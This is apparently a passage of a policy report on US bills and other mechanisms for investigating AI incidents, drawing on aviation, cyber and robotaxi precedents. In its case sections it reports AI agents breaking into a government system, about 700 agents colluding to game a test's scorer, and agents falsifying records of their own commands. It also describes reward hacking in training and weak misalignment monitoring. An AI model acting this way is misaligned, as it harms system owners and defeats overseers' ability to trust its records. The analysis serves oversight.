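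Warner's bill is much tougher before a model's release. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Refusal could cost $100,000 a day or more. That is more model access than Moran's bill or the FRONTIER Act gives officials directly, but it wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's research prototype, which was never going on sale. Warner later proposed an AI Safety Board as well. To explain incidents, that board will need the power to demand evidence, which the Risk Board lacks.

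The SAFE AI Act would leave states free to go further, according to an outline from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The July FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI incident reports, so California could no longer enforce its reporting law. General state laws would remain in force, probably including the power the California attorney general used to subpoena OpenAI.

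| Proposal | Who must report, and to whom | What officials could demand after an incident | What officials could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Designated developers, to the Secretary of Commerce within 7 days | Records and testimony bearing on whether the developer reported properly | Correction of reporting failures |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Frontier developers, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | A new audit of the largest developers, and the auditor's unredacted material | Suspension of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
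| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must report incidents | Developers must preserve forensic records, which an authority with other powers could demand | Developers must be able to shut a model down |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Nobody; NIST receives voluntary reports | Nothing specific to the incident | Nothing specific to the incident |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers must report incidents | Depends on the bill text | Depends on the bill text |

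### The Medicare breach under two bills

The break-in at Services Australia shows how differently Moran's reporting bill and Senator Markey's bill for an independent board would work. This comparison assumes that both had been law since the start of 2026, that Markey's board had its members and staff, and that the Secretary had designated OpenAI's experimental model.

| Date | What happened | AI Incident Reporting Act | Markey bill |
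|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | OpenAI doesn't know, so it has no duty yet | The board doesn't know |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | The seven days begin, if they haven't already | The board still depends on someone telling it |
| 19 August | | OpenAI's report to the Secretary is due by now | No change |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | The Secretary has had the report for three weeks | No change |
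| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | The Secretary may already be checking the report | The board hears the news and probably lacks jurisdiction |
| 28 September | OpenAI lists credentials among the data taken | OpenAI owes a supplementary report if it hasn't already sent this information | No change |

Moran's bill would clearly apply. The agent gained unauthorised access to a system, and its task was to look up spending on skin medicines, so OpenAI couldn't attribute the break-in to a hacking test. The reporting duty applies regardless of the victim's nationality.

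The Secretary would have known at least 22 days before Services Australia received its email and 36 days before the public heard. If OpenAI had not filed its report until 10 September, it could have faced a penalty of up to $44 million. But the report would still have come two months after the breach, because the reporting period can't start until the developer has some reason to believe a breach occurred.

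Services Australia might not have heard any sooner under the bill, which doesn't require the developer or the Secretary to tell a victim. The bill's clause on sharing reports within government covers US agencies, though a sensible official would probably have warned the Australian government anyway. Congressional leaders would have heard within 48 hours if the report presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, as it arguably does when an intruder has left with credentials. Otherwise, the bill's deadline for informing them is 30 days after a supplementary report.

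The subpoena would have been most useful for checking OpenAI's mistaken statement to Services Australia about credentials. If its report to the Secretary had contained the same statement, investigators could have demanded the August notes and the underlying logs, then asked the staff under oath what they knew when they filed. If the company knew about the credentials, it omitted required information. If nobody had looked closely enough, OpenAI might have complied with the bill while giving the victim false reassurance.

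Investigators would have found it harder to learn why an agent with a harmless research task broke in. They could have obtained OpenAI's explanation, if it had one, but they might not have been able to get the model itself. They would also have needed the Australian government's help to get the Australian server logs.

Markey's board could use its subpoena power to ask that question directly, but probably not about a breach of a foreign government's system.

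If the agent had broken into a US government Medicare site, the board could have taken the case, and the two bills would have worked well together. The Secretary could have passed OpenAI's report to the board in August, and the board could have questioned the staff about the cause without tying each question to a reporting rule. The restrictions on using the report would have applied to the board too, but they would have mattered little because the board would have no power to regulate or punish OpenAI.

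## The case for company-led investigation and against new compulsory powers

Congress has passed none of these bills, and President Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. Opponents of new powers to compel evidence make several independent arguments. They say that developers understand their own systems best, that existing agencies and courts can already get the evidence, that a new agency would delay useful technology, and that the government shouldn't hold so many of the companies' secrets.

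### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

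The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls, which would apply to the invented break-in at the furniture retailer roughly like this:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Effect in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and ensure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | The developer should have sealed the test network and noticed the agent leaving it |
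| Internal review team | Check that controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes problems | The team might discover that nobody had read the alert |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | The auditor might criticise the monitoring without reconstructing the break-in |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Directors would hear about the weakness, but the retailer might not |

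The main relevant commitment is a promise to prevent hacking incidents. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers do not require a company to report an incident to the government, warn the victim, preserve logs or admit an investigator.

The accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story published by CP24, reported that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The committee could embarrass a company but couldn't by itself make one hand over its logs. The accord might still have some unintended legal effect, since the FTC could treat it as deceptive if a company advertised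 a commitment and then broke it.

### What the signatories want

According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said the accord aimed to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more guarded, saying that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

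Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing and pointed to the hacking incidents. Some of the commitments repeated what the companies already did or had promised. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

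The accord itself allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, and several developers have asked for binding rules. In June, OpenAI wrote in its proposal for federal legislation, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic governments, and not companies alone, must determine "accountability mechanisms". LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in October for "real and effective" standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, including its duty to report incidents, while two trade associations, the Consumer Technology Association and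 Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill.

So the industry as a whole can't be described as opposed to regulation. But these statements support standards, testing and reports. A company could sincerely want all three and still fight a subpoena for its engineers' messages, and none of these statements commits its author to accepting one.

### Do developers investigate best?

There are good reasons to let the developer investigate. Its engineers know the network, can start within minutes and don't need permission to look at the logs. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day its staff found the stolen credentials. It's also hard to imagine a government office setting up a search like the company's review of its old records in a few weeks. Trump made a version of this argument after the signing: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

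Outside investigators could also interfere with a company's response to an incident. During a break-in, engineers might have to explain the network to government lawyers when they should be replacing stolen passwords. An order to leave a compromised server untouched could conflict with the need to shut it down.

These seem like good reasons for the developer to respond first and do much of the technical work, but much weaker reasons for keeping the evidence from everyone else afterwards. An outside investigator can also use the company's expertise. The NTSB, for example, lets manufacturers' engineers take part in its crash investigations but controls the findings.

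A developer may know its network better than anyone, but its motives may still make it badly placed to investigate its own executives. According to Duball, The New York Times cited internal emails in reporting, on the day of the accord, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the same day whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

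Supporters of company-led investigation rely on outside evaluators to correct for this. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face incident, and they have technical skills that most agencies lack. But small groups such as METR "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece that favours government-recognised private verifiers. An evaluator that hopes for future access has some reason to be tactful. California has begun to formalise the role. LaCasse reported that two laws signed in September will have a state agency designate independent verification organisations and register AI auditors.

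A subpoena power held in reserve might even help evaluators such as METR, because a developer would have less to gain from withholding information from them if it knew the government could demand it. Other industries have a longer record than AI does of how much companies hand over without that threat.

### Are existing agencies and courts enough?

This autumn's events help the case against new powers. By mid-October the FTC, California's attorney general and the European Commission had all demanded evidence without needing a new law after the break-ins. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had also sent OpenAI 16 questions about Hugging Face ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to LaCasse.

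Private lawsuits can produce evidence too. Duball reported that a legal advocacy group and a law firm had filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. If the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge would settle disputes about relevance. The prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to find and fix the causes of incidents without an agency telling it to. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

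But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a legal claim, and a near miss probably doesn't give anyone a claim. A case that does go ahead can settle with the logs still under a confidentiality order.

Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad uses of AI. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, which sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. The agencies Trump named are poorly suited to investigating these incidents. Federal hacking offences generally require intent, and OpenAI didn't ask its agent to break into the Medicare site. The CIA can't compel a company to produce evidence, because its governing statute denies it subpoena power.

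This argument, if correct, would count against any new compulsory power, including one for a no-blame board. It is strong for suspected violations but weak for near misses and honest mistakes, where the authorities have much less power to demand an explanation. Someone who accepts most of it could still support closing that gap by amending an existing agency's statute, a smaller step than creating a new body.

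### Senator Cruz's objection and the unfinished alternative

Also on 29 September, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Safety Board bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The board would set standards and see models before release, and Roll Call reported Cruz's complaint that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also described AI as a race with China and warned Congress against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner vowed to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

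Cruz's own alternative, which he has been negotiating with Senate majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, helps show what "independent judges" might mean. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported the terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

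If Cruz means court review, US law already provides much of it for evidence, since an agency generally needs a judge to enforce a subpoena. An investigation board that could only recommend changes would have little of the authority that Cruz worries about. Stopping a company from selling a product is far more intrusive than asking for its logs after a break-in. Someone who supports Cruz's draft would find it hard to oppose the subpoena on principle, but could still think the subpoena unnecessary.

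The draft also responded to a somewhat different problem. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. LaCasse, citing Semafor's sources, traced the talks largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Those fears are a reason for controls on release, but such controls would do little to help anyone find out why an agent looking up spending on skin medicines broke into a government website.

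The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. By late September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

### Delay, cost and the nuclear example

In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, Londono warned against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. The usual cautionary example is nuclear power. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a commercial reactor, and it pays the commission by the hour to review its application.

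Regulatory approval can be slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application for its first design. It applied at the end of 2016 and didn't get final certification until 2023, and its first customers cancelled their project later that year as costs rose. Two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their licences in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion in total, over twice the original estimate. Regulation was only part of the trouble in these cases. Vogtle's construction was also badly managed, and its main contractor went bankrupt. Still, a young company can't easily survive years of waiting for permission, and AI models go out of date much faster than reactors do.

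Most of that cost comes from needing approval before acting. An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong, and the developer can usually keep selling its other models while it answers questions. Suppose an investigation occupies ten engineers for six weeks, at $20,000 per engineer per week. It would cost $1.2 million, less than OpenAI's search through its own records cost in three days. If a rule instead delayed a model's release by 45 days, and the model would earn $20 million a day, the rule would postpone $900 million in revenue. These figures are invented, apart from the cost of OpenAI's search, but the gap is wide enough that the nuclear comparison applies mostly to licensing and pre-release approval.

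An investigation by a regulator can delay work as much as a slow licence if the regulator also controls when work can restart. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The plant stayed shut for two years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let it restart. The shutdown was clearly justified, but a similar delay would be a worry with an AI regulator that could suspend a model until it was satisfied, though not with a board that lacked that power.

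Nuclear power also offers one of the better precedents for company-led investigation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from incidents, mostly in confidence. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book about the institute, Joseph Rees thought it worked well, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it and could act against an operator that ignored its peers. No comparable US regulator backs the AI companies' promise to meet regularly and develop best practices.

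House Speaker Mike Johnson gave another reason for caution when he said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House report on AI. That is a valid concern about writing technical standards into a statute, but a power to demand records and testimony should stay useful for longer because it needn't mention any particular technique.

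Compulsory investigations still burden companies. A company facing several authorities could have to answer similar questions in several formats. A large developer can hire more lawyers, but a small one may have to take its security engineers off other work. Congress could reduce this burden by confining the power to serious incidents and making agencies share what they collect.

### Secrets in government hands

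Evidence from an AI incident can include model weights, users' private conversations, details of unfixed flaws in other companies' software and plans of the developer's network. Collecting it in one government office would create an attractive target. In January 2024, for example, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, but federal rules had required the plants to submit it and so to accept the risk.

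Unlike the worry about delay, this objection applies to every compulsory power, and an incident investigator may need more private data than a licensing office does. The objection is most serious when officials take copies of the data. Investigators who rerun a model on the developer's own computers don't need to take a copy of its weights, so the objection partly supports investigating on site.

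Some opponents worry more about how officials would use their access. The Cato Institute argues that it isn't the government's role to decide who is "right" on sensitive questions and compel labs to train their models accordingly. An administration that disliked a chatbot's political answers might use an incident as a pretext to demand training records, so it matters who appoints and supervises the investigators.

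But a voluntary system can still involve the government. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected on 9 September to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models, and asked Trump to publish its terms. The free-market Cato Institute was also critical, arguing in *Cato's Londoño* that a voluntary, unpublished testing framework won't reassure anyone. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, LaCasse reported.

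Companies that depend on federal contracts and goodwill may find such requests hard to refuse, and the public can't see what officials ask for or what they do with it. Someone who distrusts the government might therefore prefer a narrow statutory power, with published limits and a judge who can refuse to enforce a demand.

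## Do companies hand over enough evidence without compulsion?

The Cyber Safety Review Board gave the United States some experience of investigating without subpoena power. It worked from early 2022 until January 2025.

President Biden issued his order in May 2021, after Russian hackers had used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies. The order directed the board to review that attack first, but the board began with a flaw in Log4j, free software that runs inside a huge number of other programs. It published that report in July 2022 and a second in August 2023 on Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who extorted well-known companies.

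Tarah Wheeler, who runs a small security company, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in January 2024 that the board's first two reports mainly recommended installing updates and using better multifactor authentication, which everyone in the field already knew to do. Wheeler thought the real answers often lay "about three layers deeper" than what companies were giving the board. The third report, on Microsoft, came out 11 weeks later and went much deeper.

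### What Microsoft told the board

In May and June 2023, hackers whom the US government links to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, and the board still concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Some of the most damaging details must have come from Microsoft itself, including that it had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a big outage, and that nothing alerted staff to how old the remaining keys were. The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account of how the key was probably stolen. Microsoft had published that account in September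 2023 and admitted to the board in November that it was inaccurate, but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The board never found out how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had tested 46 theories but said it still didn't know, and that it no longer had logs that might have shown the theft. A subpoena would have let the board question Microsoft's engineers under oath about whether the company really had nothing more, though it couldn't have produced an answer that Microsoft didn't have.

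A voluntary inquiry can be severe, but Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The US government was both a victim and a very large customer. The State Department had spotted the break-in itself, using detailed logs it paid extra for, so the board had evidence from outside the company and Microsoft couldn't have kept the matter quiet. That makes the case more like the Hugging Face case than the Medicare breach, which only OpenAI knew about.

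In December 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into US telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including the board's. The inquiry stopped without a report. Subpoena power wouldn't have helped, because the secretary could still have dismissed the members.

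### The argument over giving it subpoenas

In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to give the Cyber Safety Review Board subpoena power. CISA's draft text, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, would require the board's chair to ask for the evidence first. If the response was deficient, the chair could propose a subpoena, and two-thirds of the members voting would have to approve it. They would consider whether further talks might produce the evidence, whether the company had been given reasonable time, and whether a subpoena would disrupt other government work, such as a criminal case. If the company still refused, the chair could ask the Attorney General to go to court.

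The draft would also have given companies a reason to answer the first request, because it would have restricted how information could be used if they volunteered it, but not if the board had to subpoena it. Government bodies were a large exception to the subpoena power. The board could have compelled Microsoft to explain the lost key, for example, but not the State Department to explain how it handled the alert.

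At the January 2024 hearing, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for subpoena power. Herr said subpoenas are an ordinary way to get documents in any investigation and are especially useful when a company has profits to protect. Herr also stressed that the board, like the NTSB, didn't punish anyone.

John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represented 80 large technology companies, gave three reasons against giving the board subpoena power. Congress had passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Miller wanted to see what the reports contained before the board received that power. He also feared that subpoenas would make CISA, the board's host agency, an adversary of companies that had long worked with it. His third reason was that some board members worked for technology companies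 and might compel evidence from a competitor.

The first of these objections is the weakest. Herr compared the required reports to the tabs on a folder and the board's work to the contents, and the comparison also applies to the reports in AI bills that require nothing more. The objection about competitors is much stronger, and Wheeler shared it, saying that the board as it then stood "absolutely should not have subpoena power". But it is also the easiest to fix. The department's draft barred members from outside government from the vote, while Wheeler wanted to create an independent agency with full-time investigators and then give it the power. Markey's proposed AI board is closer to Wheeler's design. Whether compulsion makes companies less willing to cooperate is harder to judge, and other industries offer better evidence on it than this hearing did.

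Senator Maggie Hassan asked all three witnesses what obstacles the board had faced without subpoena power. None named a company that had refused the board anything. This weakens the case for that power, though a board that can't compel evidence may never learn what a cooperative company left out.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left out important information even though the authorities it was dealing with had real power over it. It needed state permits to run driverless cars in California and had to report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

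On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, dragging the person about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day and didn't mention the dragging, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to show officials a video of the dragging instead of describing it, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

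California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October, 11 days after the crash. The consequences took more than a year to arrive in full:

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
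| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting to the agency |
| Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with an admission that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines total about $2.1 million, very little for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at the end of 2024.

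The department got the video without a subpoena, just by asking for it, but Cruise knew that the department could take its permits away. A frontier developer has no comparable permit to lose in the United States, so an AI investigator would need some other way to make a request hard to refuse.

The case more clearly supports the narrower point that investigators need the original evidence, not just the company's description of it. Nobody at Cruise had to make anything up for officials to get the wrong picture. But the department learned that there was more video to request only after another agency tipped it off.

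### Records that Boeing didn't have

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 that Alaska Airlines was flying out of Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to hold this "door plug" in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair rivets. Investigators wanted to know who had opened it and what they had written down.

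The NTSB could subpoena Boeing from the first day of its investigation, but two months later it still didn't have a full list of the 25 people on the factory's door team. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee this on 6 March, and her public complaint got Boeing to supply the names that same day. An unused subpoena power doesn't necessarily make a company respond quickly.

Some records, however, were missing. Boeing's procedures required workers to document the plug's removal, but the company could not find the document, and apparently nobody ever made one. Boeing's system recorded over factory camera footage after 30 days, so the September footage was gone more than two months before the accident. The aircraft's cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it continued running after the landing until it had recorded over the blowout.

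A subpoena could not have recovered any of this. The NTSB worked out most of what happened from other evidence, including a photo sent between Boeing employees that showed the plug closed without its bolts. In 2025 it blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, but it still couldn't identify who had opened the plug.

The same could easily happen with an AI agent. If the developer in the retailer's case had no system for recording who opened an alert, investigators could interview everyone on the rota and still not learn why nine days passed. Requiring companies to produce evidence after an incident wouldn't create that record, so Congress would have to require developers to keep it beforehand.

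### What OpenAI showed METR and Redwood Research

Frontier developers have sometimes given outsiders more than a US subpoena would usually get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning traces, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a Backlist repost of METR's announcements. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report.

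The Hugging Face investigation was the first big test of this arrangement on a real incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, after they had pointed out gaps in the first set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

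The investigators learned a lot from this, none of it flattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked than in stealing the answers, a different motive from the one in earlier accounts. They had also researched ways to fake their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, at least some of the commands weren't the ones the agent had run, though all the fakes that the investigators saw were small experiments.

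But OpenAI agreed to only seven questions, one of which it had asked to add. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned and collaborated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. These topics were out of bounds:

- the agents' message boards before 26 June and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
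- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to fix.

These exclusions cover most of the questions about the company rather than the model. The investigators could explain why an agent joined the attack, but they couldn't examine why OpenAI's staff let testing resume on 7 July. They also couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

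OpenAI disclosed some of the excluded topics itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. In some training runs, models had earned rewards after exploiting parts of their environment. This is an important admission, but METR didn't help check it and didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident earlier the same week and wouldn't be limited to the seven questions.

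### Who decides what the evaluators can publish

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a broad description of the terms. The investigators' private report had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30 in the published version, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Redwood Research, which also published the report, said OpenAI's feedback had led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone as well.

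A footnote in the report is more worrying than the redactions. METR's staff wrote that they knew "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" and that this had affected judgment calls in drafting and editing. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. The staff stood by their conclusions, and there's no reason to doubt them. The NTSB doesn't face the same pressure, because a harsh report can't keep it out of the next crash investigation.

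METR's reviews of Anthropic show that the terms can change a lot from one engagement to the next. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. Although METR had access by Anthropic's invitation, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support the conclusion that a certain risk was very low.

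In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version gave them the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This suggests that a developer's public account can mislead by omission, and it came to light only because Anthropic let the reviewers read both versions.

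METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take both judgments largely on trust.

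Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, has argued in a personal capacity against relying on that kind of trust. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, because the science of these risks is young and has no settled methods for measuring them.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replied that the comparison fails because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic does have that power, but the access may still be useful, since METR has already used much weaker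 access to find fault.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an internal investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026).

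The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers' joint letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reported no more specific explanation from OpenAI.

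An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company can have a good reason to punish someone for passing on trade secrets, even to an evaluator it invited. But whoever is right, an engineer who isn't sure whether METR may see a useful document now has an obvious reason to withhold it.

A subpoena would address this problem fairly directly, because the agency would specify what it wanted and the engineer would no longer have to guess how much to share. A company that fired someone for truthful testimony could also face serious legal trouble.

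### What a subpoena would have added

If a public investigator with subpoena power had arrived at OpenAI alongside METR in late July, it could have gone well beyond the seven questions, but some of the gaps would have remained.

| What METR and Redwood Research lacked | Could a subpoena have supplied it? |
|---|---|
| Records of the agents' activity before 26 June and after 13 July | Yes, if OpenAI still had them |
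| Staff messages about the 27 June alert and the 5 July outage | Yes, apart from any that legal privilege protects |
| Executives' testimony about pressure to test faster | Yes |
| The exact time of each action by an agent | Perhaps, if a court thought the effort reasonable |
| Use of the main research model | Only if the law also covered access to models |
| Parts of transcripts lost when an agent's workspace reset itself | No |

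The exact times were hard to recover mostly because of the resources required. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them all with the time and computing power available, but it retrieved 20, which the investigators used to check their own estimates. A company that is helping voluntarily can reasonably stop there, whereas a subpoena would require it to justify stopping.

Compelling evidence would help most with staff messages and testimony. Everything METR saw at OpenAI concerned the agents or came from researchers who had agreed to talk. Developers seem more willing to expose their models' mistakes than their managers' decisions. There are too few cases to be sure, but developers have an incentive to behave this way, and the topics OpenAI ruled out fit the pattern.

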